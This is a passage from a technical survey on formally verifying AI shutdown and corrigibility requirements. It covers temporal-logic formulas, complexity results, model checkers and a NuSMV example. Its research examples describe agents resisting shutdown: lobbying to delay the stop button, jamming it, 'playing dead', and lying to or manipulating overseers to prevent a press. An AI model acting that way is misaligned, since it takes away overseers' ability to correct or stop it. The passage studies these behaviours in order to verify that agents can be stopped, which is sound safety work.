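*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) shows how precisely the incentives have to balance. A simulated agent runs a car factory. It earns 2 for each petrol car until people press a button to end petrol production, and loses 2 for each one after that. An electric car earns 1 both before and after the press. Without lobbying, people press the button after six steps, but the agent can build nine cars instead of ten and use the spare capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press. Whenever lobbying had any effect, the agent lobbied for a later press. Holtman then varied the reward for electric cars after the press. At 1.5 the agent lobbied for a later press, at 2.5 for an earlier one, and at 2 it did not lobby.

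Holtman's solution is a safety layer that makes the agent calculate the right balance when someone presses the stop button. He proves that the resulting agent satisfies all five conditions of Soares and colleagues, and that it has an incentive to protect important parts of the layer. The proofs cover a large set of "non-hostile universes", in which no outside force is strong enough to break the safety features. Holtman also reports a case, from one of his later papers, in which an agent satisfies all the conditions but is still less corrigible than one would like.

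Other work states the condition without a correction term. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models shutdown as a game in which the agent can block or cause its own shutdown. The condition is that when the agent should shut down, blocking must always be worse for it than some other option.

### Shutdown instructability

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, define a requirement on behaviour that also takes the human's interests into account. In their model, H = 0 means that the human requests shutdown, S = 0 means that the agent and any agents it has built have shut down, and U is the human's utility. An agent is "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions:

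- Obedience: P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. If the human requests shutdown, shutdown follows.
- Vigilance: the agent ensures that the human requests shutdown whenever, given what she knows, she should expect a better result from shutdown than from letting the agent continue.
- Caution: the expected value of U under shutdown is at least 0, so the agent has not made itself so indispensable that switching it off does harm.

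The "do" in the first condition means we force the request to occur in the model, even if the agent has made sure it would never occur. G(stop → F off) does not force the request. It resembles Carey and Everitt's weaker form of obedience, P(S ≠ 0, H = 0) = 0, which an agent can satisfy by preventing every request.

Vigilance is more permissive than non-interference. The agent may influence the human as long as she still requests shutdown when she should. It may even manipulate her into being more watchful. Carey and Everitt point out that vigilance also leaves room for other manipulation. For example, an agent could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power.

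Carey and Everitt's three conditions guarantee that the agent's expected effect on the human is not negative. Rules about only the button do not guarantee this. Nayebi (2025) proves in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* that an agent can leave the button alone, obey it and pursue its goal but still do net harm, and that a beneficial agent can break the rules. However, two of the three conditions refer to the human's utility, which a transition system does not contain. To check them, the modeller has to put numbers on what the human wants.

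### What a formula about behaviour leaves out

Behaviour is easier to test than motive. Carey and Everitt note that a behavioural definition doesn't require access to the agent's internals or the assumption that it maximises utility. This matters for agents built on language models, whose utility functions nobody can write down.

However, a formula about behaviour does not capture what the agent would do if it had other options. Thornley gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program that cannot prevent anyone from switching it off. Whether it shuts down therefore "depends only on what we want", and it would pass a non-interference check whatever its goals were. An agent that tries to jam the button in every run but always fails in the model would also pass, although Thornley's requirement forbids even trying. Soares and colleagues think it unwise to build a system that wants to resist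 shutdown but cannot, since a capable agent may find a way that its designers missed.

The agent may also meet situations that the model does not contain. In *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) studied whether an agent that does not resist shutdown in one model still shuts down in a slightly different one. For agents that are nearly optimal for a known reward function, they proved that a small enough change to the model raises the bound on the expected time to shutdown by only one step. The exception is an agent that "plays dead" by entering a state that closely resembles shutdown but that it can leave. Adding such a state can be an arbitrarily small change and can produce an agent that never shuts down. Nayebi proved that if an adversary can modify the agent freely, whether the agent will ever break the rules is undecidable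 in general.

### A shutdown module that can be verified on its own

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) argues that the stop button should not depend on the rest of the agent being correct. He was responding to a proposal that an agent uncertain about human values will obey a shutdown command because the command is evidence about those values. The proposal works only if the agent correctly models what the command means, but people need a stop button most when something in the agent is wrong.

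In Carey's example, there is a 10% chance that the agent's reward function contains a sign error. A faulty agent that decides for itself whether to obey will ignore the command, and half the time this causes a loss of 50. This lowers the human's average result by 2.5, and since she can never gain more than 2, she loses on average whatever orders she gives. If the code forces the agent to obey, she can gain 0.9 on average. But if the agent can reach its goal by a route that avoids the states where the button works, her average result is negative again.

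Carey therefore proposes a small, simple module that watches for shutdown commands and overrides the agent's actions. Ideally, engineers could rigorously verify the module's code. The agent should have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module, and some small incentive to keep it, even if its designers have made large errors elsewhere.

Model checking suits the override because an engineer can model the module in detail and let the rest of the agent do anything at any step, except alter the module. If "cut" means that the module has cut the agent's power, a proof of G(stop → X cut) in this model holds whatever errors the rest of the agent contains. The assumption that the agent cannot alter or bypass the module needs separate support, either from the agent's incentives, as Carey proposes, or from hardware that puts the module out of its reach. The module also does not prevent the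 agent from persuading the overseer not to send the stop signal.

### Influence that an overseer would want

Sometimes an agent should influence whether its overseer presses stop. Suppose it controls a crane carrying a load over a street, and the overseer is about to press stop. Warning the overseer that the load would fall makes a press less likely, so non-interference forbids the warning. Soares and colleagues acknowledge the general problem. An agent that takes extra care to ensure that a new subagent obeys shutdown commands may reassure its programmers and so make them less likely to press stop, but this is not manipulation.

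An agent may also have good reason to ask people to press the button, for example after it discovers a fault in itself. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) go further and defend building agents whose goal is to shut down. They argue that the risk of such agents manipulating people into pressing the button is not so serious, and that an agent with access to its own off-button would simply press it. Soares and colleagues worry about an agent without such access, which might do harm on purpose to make people shut it down.

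Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, weakens Thornley's requirement in three ways. The weaker version applies only in specified circumstances, C, because desirable behaviour may depend on the circumstances. It refers to shutdown requests, which need not come from a button. It also drops the ban on causing requests, since Thorstad does not assume that it is bad for an agent to encourage its own shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe. In C, the agent must shut down on request and must not try to prevent requests. It must otherwise pursue its goals competently. For arguments about existential risk, Thorstad takes C to be the circumstances in which the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe.

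To write this as formulas, let "c" be true throughout a run in which the circumstances hold, and let "pressed" be true from the first request onwards. The first condition is G((c ∧ stop) → F off). The ban on preventing requests becomes

∀π₁ ∀π₂ ((c₁ ∧ c₂ ∧ G(alert₁ ↔ alert₂) ∧ G ¬message₂) → G(pressed₂ → pressed₁))

Here π₂ is a run in which the agent stays silent. If the overseer requests shutdown in that run, she must do so at least as early in any other run with the same alerts. Like the first non-interference formula, this one assumes that the overseer responds consistently.

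If c is true whenever there is an alert, R1 and R2 still violate the formula, since the message prevents a press that silence would have allowed. An agent that reports its own fault and so causes an extra press now satisfies the formula. So does the crane's warning, if the modeller has left that situation out of C. But outside C the agent may also lie to prevent a press, because the formula does not restrict it there.

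The modeller can allow true warnings but not false ones by changing the baseline. In π₂ the agent now gives the overseer a full and true report before she decides, instead of staying silent, and both runs must also agree on whether a load is hanging over the street. If there is a load, the informed overseer waits, so a warning does not prevent a press she would have made with full information. If there is no load, the informed overseer presses, and an agent that prevents this with a false warning violates the formula. This brings the requirement close to Carey and Everitt's vigilance, but the model now has to record which of the agent's statements are true.

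## What each logic costs to check

The requirements in the last four sections take very different amounts of computation to check. A checker can confirm that an agent never enters a forbidden state by visiting each state of the model at most once. No program can determine, for every model, whether two overseers who see different screens can together force an agent to shut down.

Complexity theory sorts problems into classes by how the time or memory they need grows with the size of the input, which here is the model together with the formula. These are the classes that matter for temporal logics, from cheapest to most expensive:

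- NL: a program needs only enough memory for a few pointers into the input, if it may guess which step to follow next.
- P: the time grows as a fixed power of the input size, such as its square.
- NP: a program can confirm a "yes" in polynomial time if someone supplies evidence for it. In coNP, this is true of a "no".
- Δ₂ᴾ: polynomial time is enough if the program may consult a solver for NP problems.
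- PSPACE: a polynomial amount of memory is enough, but the time may be exponential.
- EXPTIME and 2EXPTIME: the time may grow as 2ⁿ, or as 2 to the power of 2ⁿ. For n = 10 the second number has 309 digits.
- Non-elementary: no fixed number of stacked exponentials bounds the time.
- Undecidable: no program always halts with the right answer.

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. Nobody has proved that NP or PSPACE problems need more than polynomial time, but every known algorithm for the complete ones takes exponential time in the worst case. A particular short formula can take much less time to check than this worst case.

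### Costs by logic

Sistla and Clarke established the complexity of LTL model checking in 1985, and Bauland, Mundhenk and colleagues identified which fragments are easier to check in *The Tractability of Model-Checking for LTL* (2008). Clarke, Emerson and Sistla gave the standard algorithm for CTL in 1986. Malvone surveys the results for games between players, and Arias, Jamroga and colleagues add time limits in *Strategic (Timed) Computation Tree Logic* (2023). Two of the hardest cases are Strategy Logic, covered in *Reasoning About Strategies* (2011), and ATL with imperfect information and perfect recall, for which Dima and Ţiplea (2011) proved model checking undecidable.

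The last three rows of the table cover probabilistic models. In a Markov chain, every step has a probability. In a Markov decision process, the policy picks an action, which determines the probabilities of the next state. PCTL replaces the A and E of CTL with bounds such as "with probability at least 0.99". Hansson and Jonsson introduced it for Markov chains, and Bianco and de Alfaro extended it to decision processes. Courcoubetis and Yannakakis established the complexity of checking LTL on both kinds of model in 1995.

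| Logic or fragment | Requirement it serves | Complexity | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariants | the agent never enters a forbidden state | NL-complete | Bauland and colleagues |
| LTL with F and G only | every stop command leads to off | coNP-complete | Bauland and colleagues |
| Full LTL | no deletion until approval | PSPACE-complete | Bauland and colleagues |
| CTL | off stays reachable | P-complete | Clarke, Emerson and Sistla |
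| CTL* | obedience and reachability in one formula | PSPACE-complete | follows from the rows for LTL and ATL* |
| Epistemic CTL | act only if you know you are authorised | P-complete | follows from the row for CTL |
| ATL, perfect information | the human can force off | P-complete | Malvone |
| ATL*, perfect information | a player can force a result that takes a full LTL formula to state | 2EXPTIME-complete (PSPACE-complete without memory) | Malvone |
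| ATL, imperfect information, no memory | an operator with a limited screen can force off | Δ₂ᴾ-complete | Malvone |
| ATL, imperfect information, with memory | the same, for operators who remember what they saw | undecidable | Dima and Ţiplea |
| Strategy Logic | the human can stop an agent that keeps to its strategy | non-elementary | *Reasoning About Strategies* |
| Strategy Logic, one-goal fragment | ATL* requirements with named strategies | 2EXPTIME-complete | *Reasoning About Strategies* |
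| HyperLTL, ∀ only | same alerts, same presses | NL-complete in the model | Finkbeiner |
| HyperLTL, one alternation of ∀ and ∃ | every run has a silent twin | PSPACE-complete in the model | Finkbeiner |
| HyperLTL, k alternations | comparisons with more layers of "for all" and "there is" | k − 1 exponentials of memory in the model | Finkbeiner |
| Timed CTL | an answer within 24 hours | PSPACE-complete | Arias and colleagues |
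| Metric temporal logic, continuous time | an event exactly 24 hours later | undecidable | Arias and colleagues |
| PCTL on chains and decision processes | off with probability at least 0.99 | P | Hansson and Jonsson; Bianco and de Alfaro |
| LTL on Markov chains | an LTL rule for a known random policy | PSPACE-complete | Courcoubetis and Yannakakis |
| LTL on decision processes | an LTL rule for every policy | 2EXPTIME-complete | Courcoubetis and Yannakakis |

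Three of these entries need a short argument. Bauland and colleagues study whether some path satisfies a formula, which is NP-complete if F is the only temporal operator. Allowing G as well doesn't change this, because G p is equivalent to ¬F ¬p. Model checking tests whether every path satisfies the formula, so the NP-complete cases become coNP-complete and the PSPACE-complete cases stay PSPACE-complete.

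CTL* is the fragment of ATL* whose only strategy quantifier is ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩, which means the same as A. No player chooses a strategy in this fragment, so memory makes no difference and the lower ATL* complexity, PSPACE, applies.

To evaluate K authorised in epistemic CTL, a checker groups the states by the agent's local state and marks each group in which "authorised" is true in every state. This takes little more computation than checking CTL alone. The method is correct if the agent knows only what its current local state contains. If the agent also remembers everything it has observed, the complexity can become non-elementary as formulas nest the knowledge operators of several agents.

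### Long formulas and separate checks

For LTL, checking time grows exponentially with the length of the formula but linearly with the size of the model. The checker turns the negated formula into an automaton that accepts paths violating the original formula. This automaton may need a state for every combination of subformulas that could be true. The checker then pairs the automaton's states with the model's. Lichtenstein and Pnueli argued in 1985 that this is tolerable in practice because formulas are short and models are large. The automaton for G(stop → F off) needs only two states, one for before a stop command that never leads to off and one for after it. With the six-state example agent, that makes at most 12 pairs.

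CTL checking takes time linear in both the size of the model and the length of the formula. The checker goes through the subformulas from smallest to largest and marks the states where each is true. AG(stop → AF off) has five subformulas, counting the whole formula, and the example agent has 6 states and 12 steps, so the check takes on the order of 5 × (6 + 12) = 90 operations. LTL checking takes time exponential in the length of the formula, but a single permission or shutdown formula is too short for that to matter, so speed is rarely a reason to choose one logic over the other.

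Exponential growth in automaton size matters for long specifications, but an engineer can avoid it there by checking each requirement separately. Suppose a specification consists of ten LTL formulas of length 10. Joining them with "and" may produce an automaton with about 2¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰, states, while checking them one at a time requires ten automata with at most about 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states each. The verdict is the same because a conjunction is true on every path exactly when each of its parts is true on every path. Separate checks also show which requirement failed. Any fairness assumption must be included as a premise in every check.

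A conjunction of abilities can't be checked one part at a time. In the example agent, the human can ensure that no stop command ever comes, ⟨⟨H⟩⟩G ¬stop, and can also force the agent off eventually, ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off. No single strategy does both, so ⟨⟨H⟩⟩(G ¬stop ∧ F off) is false.

Nor does it work for rules about combinations. Suppose ten records together identify a patient, and an agent may read any of them but not all ten:

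¬(F read₁ ∧ F read₂ ∧ … ∧ F read₁₀)

This property is a disjunction, which can be true on every path even if none of its parts is true on every path. The checker therefore has to track which of the ten records the agent has read, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. As the number of records grows, the problem becomes as hard as Boolean satisfiability (SAT). Any SAT formula can be encoded as a model in which each path assigns true or false to every variable and collects a label for each clause it satisfies. A path that collects every label then gives a solution to the formula.

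Bauland and colleagues found that it is hard to predict which fragments can be checked efficiently. Their results imply that a requirement built from labels, negated labels, F, G and "and" can be checked in NL, whereas deciding whether some path satisfies a formula made of nested untils is NP-hard even without "and", "or" and "not".

### Strategies

Checking ATL takes little more time than checking CTL, but checking ATL* is in a much higher complexity class, 2EXPTIME, because a player must choose moves without knowing the future. The usual automaton for an LTL formula is nondeterministic, so it can guess what will happen later. For FG p, it guesses the moment after which p is always true. This works when the checker is searching for a path, because it can choose the rest of the path to fit the guess. In a game, the opponent's next moves may prove the guess wrong, so the checker needs a deterministic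 automaton, which can be exponentially larger than the nondeterministic one. Checking LTL on Markov decision processes takes a long time for the same reason, since a policy can't depend on random outcomes that haven't happened yet. In both cases, the time grows this quickly only with the size of the formula, and for a fixed formula it is polynomial in the size of the model.

With imperfect information, the backward search for ATL no longer works. For strategies without memory, Arias and colleagues describe a procedure that guesses a strategy, deletes every step that conflicts with it and runs an ordinary CTL check on what remains. The guess takes the most computation, because a player with two moves in each of 100 distinguishable states has 2¹⁰⁰ strategies. Jamroga and Kurpiewski (2023) note in *Pretty Good Strategies and Where to Find Them* that most algorithms try all of them in the worst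 case. Their own algorithm starts with a strategy that may depend on information the player lacks, and removes the conflicting choices step by step. In models with few indistinguishable states, it found valid strategies where other methods consistently failed, but a valid strategy may still exist when the algorithm does not find one.

An engineer who already has a strategy in mind can skip the search. For "press, whatever the screen shows", the engineer deletes every step in which the human could press but does not, and then checks AF off. In the example agent, each working state then leads only to stopping, and stopping leads to off, so the formula is true. In the faulty variant, the loop between stopping and delete remains, so the formula is false.

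The same procedure handles a richer logic, Strategic CTL, at no extra cost in complexity class when information is imperfect and strategies have no memory. It allows A and E after a strategy operator. If V marks rule violations, as in the encoding of prohibitions, we can write

⟨⟨H⟩⟩(AG ¬V ∧ EF delete)

The human can supervise the agent in a way that prevents every violation and still lets it do some work. Without the second condition, a human who refuses every request would satisfy the property.

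Strategy Logic is far harder to check. Checking its one-goal fragment stays in 2EXPTIME, but each group of strategy quantifiers in this fragment must assign new strategies to all the players. The requirement that the human can stop an agent that keeps to its strategy falls outside this fragment, because the inner quantifier assigns a new strategy only to the human.

### Comparing runs and measuring time

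A checker runs two copies of the model side by side to check that the same alerts lead to the same presses, so six states become 36 pairs of states. The problem is still in NL in the size of the model, but squaring a large model can make it too large to check.

The silent-twin requirement is harder to check because the checker must look for a run that has no twin. It builds an automaton for the runs that have a twin and then constructs the complement, which can be exponentially larger. Clarkson and colleagues proved that each further alternation of quantifiers adds another exponential. The increase may be smaller in practice. *AutoHyper* (2023) tested a checker on random formulas with one to four alternations, and the running time rose much less than the theory suggests, though random formulas may not resemble real requirements.

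The difficulty of checking also depends on the shape of the model. According to Finkbeiner, every HyperLTL formula takes little computation to check on a tree, where runs branch but never rejoin, and checking stays within PSPACE on any model without loops. A model of an agent that always finishes within a fixed number of steps has no loops apart from the one that repeats the final state.

The difficulty of checking deadlines depends largely on whether formulas can require an exact delay or only an upper limit. Model checking timed CTL is PSPACE-complete. Metric temporal logic is undecidable in continuous time, because a formula can require every event to recur exactly one hour later. Any number of events can fit into an hour, so they can encode a computer's whole memory, and the events of the next hour can encode that memory after one more step of computation. Alur, Feder and Henzinger showed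 in the 1990s that the logic becomes decidable if no formula may require an exact delay. The deadline G(asked → F≤24 ¬asked) meets this condition because it sets only an upper limit.

Arias and colleagues report a similar gap for the timed version of ATL in which time advances in whole units. Model checking is EXPTIME-complete in general, but polynomial for formulas without exact time constraints. The exponential comes only from the notation for numbers, because F=86400 is short to write but may require the checker to count every second of a day.

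### State explosion

All these figures apply when the checker receives the model as a list of states and steps. Most models are first described as separate components, and their joint states are all the combinations of component states. Ten copies of the example agent, which has six states and 12 steps, have 6¹⁰ = 60,466,176 joint states. If one agent moves at a time, there are 10 × 12 × 6⁹ = 1,209,323,520 steps between them. If all ten move at once, there are 12¹⁰ = 61,917,364,224 steps.

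A linear algorithm can still handle the sixty million states of a ten-agent system. Twenty agents have 3.7 × 10¹⁵ states, which would take 3.7 petabytes to store at one byte each. Comparing two runs of the ten-agent system involves the same number of pairs of states. A shorter formula does not help in either case, because the difficulty comes from the size of the model.

These numbers depend on how the agents receive stop commands. If one command reaches all ten in the same step, they are either all working, all stopping or all off, and the system has only 4¹⁰ + 2 = 1,048,578 states. The model with separate commands is about 58 times larger, but only that model includes runs in which some agents keep working after others have stopped. An engineer who chooses the smaller model therefore assumes that a stop command always reaches all ten agents in the same step.

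Programs are compact descriptions too. One with 40 true-or-false variables can have 2⁴⁰ states, about 1.1 trillion. If we measure the input by the length of the program instead of the number of states, checking an invariant goes from NL to PSPACE, CTL from P to PSPACE, and ATL from P to EXPTIME. LTL stays in PSPACE, so LTL and CTL are in the same complexity class for programs. The checker can save memory by regenerating states as it needs them, but it may then take exponential time.

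State explosion also affects games with imperfect information. Jamroga and Kurpiewski point out that the Δ₂ᴾ bound is relative to the size of the full list of joint states, so it does not account for the explosion in the size of that list.

### Delegation without a depth limit

If an agent can start a subagent and wait for its result, and the subagent can do the same, no finite transition system contains every possible chain of delegation. A pushdown system, which has a finite set of states and a stack, can represent all of these chains. When an agent starts a subagent, the system pushes a record of where the caller must resume onto the stack, and pops it when the subagent finishes.

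Suppose the example agent, once in the `granted` state, can start a copy of itself to prepare the deletion, and moves to `delete` when the copy is off. If a stop command reaches only the running copy, that copy turns off, and the agent that started it resumes and deletes the file, which violates G(stop → G ¬delete). The same violation can occur at any depth when copies start further copies.

The check is decidable even though the system has infinitely many configurations. While a subagent runs, nothing deeper in the stack can affect it, so the checker only has to compute, for each state in which the subagent can start, the states in which it can finish. With six states, there are at most 36 pairs of start and finish states, however deep the stack is. Bouajjani, Esparza and Maler showed in 1997 that reachability in a pushdown system can be checked in polynomial time. LTL model checking is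 EXPTIME-complete for pushdown systems, but for a fixed formula it takes time polynomial in the size of the system.

The method requires each calling agent to wait until its call returns. If two agents with their own stacks run in parallel and exchange messages, they can simulate a Turing machine, with one stack holding the left half of the tape and the other the right half. Even reachability is then undecidable.

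### Four undecidable questions

Undecidability proofs often use a Turing machine, an abstract computer with an unlimited tape that it reads and writes one cell at a time. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide for every such machine whether it ever halts. If we can build, for any given Turing machine, a model that violates a requirement exactly when that machine halts, then no program can check that requirement for every model.

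Dima and Ţiplea encode a Turing machine in a model-checking problem for ATL with imperfect information and memory. Players 1 and 2 try to keep the label "ok" true forever, which is written ⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩G ok. Player 3 chooses branches, and each resulting path follows either one cell of the tape or the separator between two cells, so the paths at a given depth together represent the whole tape. When the machine's head moves right from a cell, player 1 announces the move on that cell's path. Player 1 cannot distinguish this path from that of the separator on the right, so player 1 must announce the same move there. Player 2 repeats the announcement at the separator, and because player 2 cannot distinguish the separator from the next cell, the move is also announced at that cell. For a move to the left, the players swap roles. Any wrong announcement leads to an error state without the label "ok".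 Players 1 and 2 can therefore succeed only by simulating the machine correctly, and only if it never halts.

The proof requires two cooperating players who see different things, so it does not apply to a single overseer. For her, a checker can track the set of states she considers possible. A six-state model has 63 such sets, and the number grows exponentially with the number of states, but the problem is decidable. *Decidability results for ATL\* with imperfect information and perfect recall* shows that the problem is also decidable for groups whose players can be ranked so that each sees at least as much as those below, even if the ranking changes during play. A company that requires two people to carry out a shutdown together can therefore make this requirement decidable by showing one of them everything the other sees. Restricting the strategies also helps. For "natural strategies",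 which are made of simple rules, Malvone gives a complexity no higher than PSPACE, even when the strategies use memory.

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved in 1976 that it is undecidable whether an access-control system is safe, meaning that a given right never leaks to someone who should not have it. Their model is a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each object, and a list of rights in each cell. Commands test for some rights, then add or remove others, and can also create rows and columns. The proof encodes a Turing machine in this table, with one program for each tape cell. A program's rights over itself encode the symbol in its tape cell, and a right over the next program links neighbouring tape cells. The system creates a new program whenever the machine needs more tape, and the given right leaks only when the machine halts.

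An agent that can start new agents and grant them rights has everything this proof requires. If no command can create rows or columns, the table is finite and the question is PSPACE-complete. A fixed limit on the number of agents and files therefore makes the question decidable, though answering it may still take a lot of computation.

First-order LTL, which can tie an approval to a particular file, is undecidable without restrictions. If the number of files is unlimited, they can represent the tape cells of a Turing machine, with one predicate giving the symbol in each cell and another linking neighbouring cells. A formula can then require each moment to follow from the previous one by the machine's rules. Hodkinson, Wolter and Zakharyaschev showed in 2000 that much of the difficulty comes from formulas that track two or more objects through time at once. In their "monodic" fragments, each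 temporal operator may apply only to a formula with at most one free variable, and several of these fragments are decidable. The rule that each deleted file needs an unrevoked approval meets this condition, since f is the only free variable in ¬revoked(f) S approved(f).

Nayebi applies the halting problem to agents. For any program P, he describes an agent that runs P, performs one forbidden action if P halts, and otherwise stays idle. A verifier that could tell for every agent whether it will ever break the rules of corrigibility could therefore tell whether any program halts, which no algorithm can do. The theorem covers arbitrary agents, including any that an attacker has rewritten. Nayebi considers restricting the class of agents to avoid this problem, but thinks people are unlikely to do so.

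Nayebi offers a decidable case instead, in which the verifier checks only a fixed number of steps. With a limit of 1,000 steps, the agent that runs P passes if it doesn't misbehave by step 1,000, even if it misbehaves at step 1,001. He claims that a randomised program can check such a horizon in polynomial time without revealing the agent's internals. But his definition of "safe" requires the probability of a violation to be exactly zero, which sampling cannot establish. If a million test runs contain no violation, the probability could still be as high as about three in a million, at 95% confidence.

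These theorems don't rule out proofs about particular agents. Carey's shutdown module, for example, can be checked because the model lets the rest of the agent take any action that leaves the module intact, so checking doesn't require predicting what the agent will do.

### The cheapest adequate check

A checker can treat most of the permission requirements as invariants, even though their formulas use W, S or nested G. The model needs one extra bit to record the earlier events that the formula refers to. For G(stop → G ¬delete), the bit "stopped" becomes true at the first stop command and stays true, and the invariant is ¬(stopped ∧ delete). For approvals, the bit becomes true when a human approves and false when the agent deletes or someone revokes the approval. The agent violates the requirement if it enters delete while the bit is false. Each bit at most doubles the number of states.

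| Requirement | Cheapest adequate check | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| A fresh, unrevoked approval before each deletion | invariant with one bit | at most 2 times the states |
| The same for each of ten files | invariant with ten bits | at most 1,024 times the states |
| An approved action is possible | CTL, AG(approved → EX delete) | none |
| Every request gets an answer | CTL with a declared fairness assumption | small |
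| An answer within n steps | invariant with a counter | at most about n times the states |
| No deletion after a stop command | invariant with one bit | at most 2 times the states |
| Every stop command leads to off | CTL, AG(stop → AF off) | none |
| Off stays reachable | CTL, AG EF off | none |
| The human can force off | ATL, or CTL after fixing the human's strategy | none for one strategy that works everywhere |
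| The agent's messages do not change presses | HyperLTL with ∀ only | the square of the states |
| The probability of a press stays the same | the highest and lowest probability over all policies | polynomial, but the model needs probabilities |

Strategy Logic is missing from the table because engineers can often avoid it. Suppose we require that the agent has a strategy that achieves its task and always leaves the human able to stop it. Checking this takes a lot of computation because the checker has to find the strategy. If a designer supplies one as a finite set of rules, we can build it into the model. The human is then the only player who still has choices, so "the human can force off" means the same as EF off. We can then check the requirement in two parts, using LTL for the task and CTL for AG EF off.

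## Building the model and running the checker

After choosing a formula, an engineer works in a fixed order: decide how much detail the model needs, list its states and steps, attach labels, write the model in a checker's input language, run the checker, read any counterexample, fix what was wrong, and run all the checks again. The checker does the search automatically, but a mistake in any other step can lead it to return "true" for a system other than the intended one.

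### From software to states, steps and labels

The model needs at least enough detail to check the requirements. The requirements for the file-deleting agent concern requests, approvals, deletions and stop commands, so the model can leave out the contents of the files and the wording of the agent's messages. It must include whether a deletion can continue after a stop command, because that is the difference between the example agent and the faulty variant.

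If the engineer does not know whether the software can take a certain step, it is safer to include the step when checking a requirement about all paths. An unnecessary step can only cause a false alarm, while a missing one can hide a fault. For the E in AG EF off, which requires only that some path leads to off, it is safer to leave the step out, because a step the software cannot take could make an agent look stoppable when it is not.

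Some agent frameworks store the workflow as a graph, so a program can read the states and steps from it. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that does this for four frameworks. LangGraph lists nodes and edges explicitly. CrewAI has a list of tasks and a setting for whether they run in sequence or under a manager. AutoGen specifies which agent may speak after which, and Google ADK nests agents inside sequential, parallel and looping groups. The tool converts all four into one kind of graph, whose nodes have types such as "language model", "tool", "router" and "human". Where a language model chooses the next node, the graph keeps every possible choice, so it is an over-approximation.

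An agent built as a single loop around a language model has no such graph. The engineer can instead model the surrounding code, such as the permission check, the approval queue and the stop handler, and assume that the language model may request any action at any time.

Labelling errors are easy to miss. In LangGraph workflows, Agentproof by default labels a node as a human step if its name contains "human". It would label a node called "manager_approval" as a language-model call, causing a false alarm. The opposite error is worse, because if a node called "summarise_human_feedback" is labelled as a human step, every path through it looks supervised. Xavier and colleagues list more reliable methods, such as reading LangGraph's own markers for interruptions or requiring developers to annotate human steps.

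### Encoding the agent for a checker

In the input language of NuSMV, the example agent and three of its requirements look like this:

```
MODULE main
VAR
  state : {plan, ask, granted, delete, stopping, off};
ASSIGN
  init(state) := plan;
  next(state) := case
    state = plan    : {plan, ask, stopping};
    state = ask     : {granted, plan, stopping};
    state = granted : {delete, stopping};
    state = delete  : {plan, stopping};
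    TRUE            : off;
  esac;

LTLSPEC G (state = stopping -> G state != delete)
LTLSPEC ((state != delete) U (state = granted)) | G (state != delete)
CTLSPEC AG EF (state = off)
```

Braces list the states that can come next, and the checker considers all of them. The second requirement is ¬delete W approved, written with other operators because NuSMV has no W operator. To make the faulty variant, we insert "state = stopping : {off, delete};" above the line that begins with TRUE.

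The TRUE line covers every state not listed above it. If the engineer forgot the line for delete, the model would send the agent from delete straight to off, and NuSMV would report no error.

The choice of tool depends mainly on the logic of the requirement.

| Tool | Model language | Requirements it checks |
|---|---|---|
| SPIN | Promela, which describes processes that exchange messages | LTL and assertions in the code |
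| NuSMV | SMV, which gives rules for the next value of each variable | LTL and CTL |
| PRISM | its own language of guarded steps with probabilities | PCTL, LTL and CTL |
| MCMAS | ISPL, which gives each agent its own local state and actions | CTL, knowledge (K) and ATL |
| TLC | TLA+, which describes steps by logical formulas | invariants and formulas about all paths, with fairness |

SPIN and TLC cannot check AG EF off directly because their formulas lack the path quantifier E. Checking "the human can force off" requires MCMAS, unless the engineer fixes the human's strategy in advance and checks the resulting property as a CTL formula. None of the five checkers accepts HyperLTL, but an engineer can check a ∀∀ formula by putting two copies of the agent in one model.

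Writing a model by hand takes effort. Xavier and colleagues needed about 60 lines of Promela to model an email workflow with eight nodes and seven edges.

### Two searches by hand

To evaluate EF off, a CTL checker works backwards from the states where off is true. In each round it adds every state that has at least one step into the set found so far.

| Round | States in the set |
|---|---|
| 0 | off |
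| 1 | off, stopping |
| 2 | off, stopping, plan, ask, granted, delete |

A third round would add no states, so the search ends. EF off is true in all six states, which makes AG EF off true as well. The faulty variant gives the same three rows because it adds a step without removing any.

For AF off, the checker adds a state to the set only if all its successors are already in the set. In the example agent, it adds stopping in the first round because off is that state's only successor. It adds nothing after that, because plan can go to itself, both ask and delete can go to plan, and granted can go to delete. AF off is therefore false in plan, and the checker can build a counterexample by following steps that stay outside the set, in this case the loop on plan. In the faulty variant, the checker doesn't add stopping either, because stopping can go to delete.

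An LTL checker works forwards instead, and combines the model with an automaton. For ¬delete W approved, the automaton needs three states:

| Automaton state | After "approved" | After "delete" | After any other label |
|---|---|---|---|
| waiting | cleared | violated | waiting |
| cleared | cleared | cleared | cleared |
| violated | violated | violated | violated |

The automaton starts in waiting and reads the label of each state the agent enters. Each product state pairs an agent state with an automaton state, so there are 6 × 3 = 18 product states. The search starts from (plan, waiting) and adds (ask, waiting) and (stopping, waiting), then (off, waiting) and (granted, cleared). After approval the automaton stays in cleared, and the agent can still reach all six of its states. The reachable product states are therefore 4 with waiting and 6 with cleared, or 10 in total. None of them contains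 violated, so the formula is true.

In the faulty variant, the search also finds a step from (stopping, waiting) to (delete, violated). Tracing back to the start gives the counterexample plan, stopping, delete. A breadth-first search, which examines shorter runs before longer ones, always finds a shortest counterexample. SPIN searches depth-first by default, following one run as far as it goes before trying another. If it explored the ask state before the stopping state, it would return the longer run plan, ask, stopping, delete.

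For liveness formulas, the checker must also search for a lasso, a path from an initial state into a loop. For G(stop → F off), it looks for a reachable loop on which the agent has received a stop command but never turns off, such as the faulty variant's loop between stopping and delete.

### Reading the counterexample and repairing the fault

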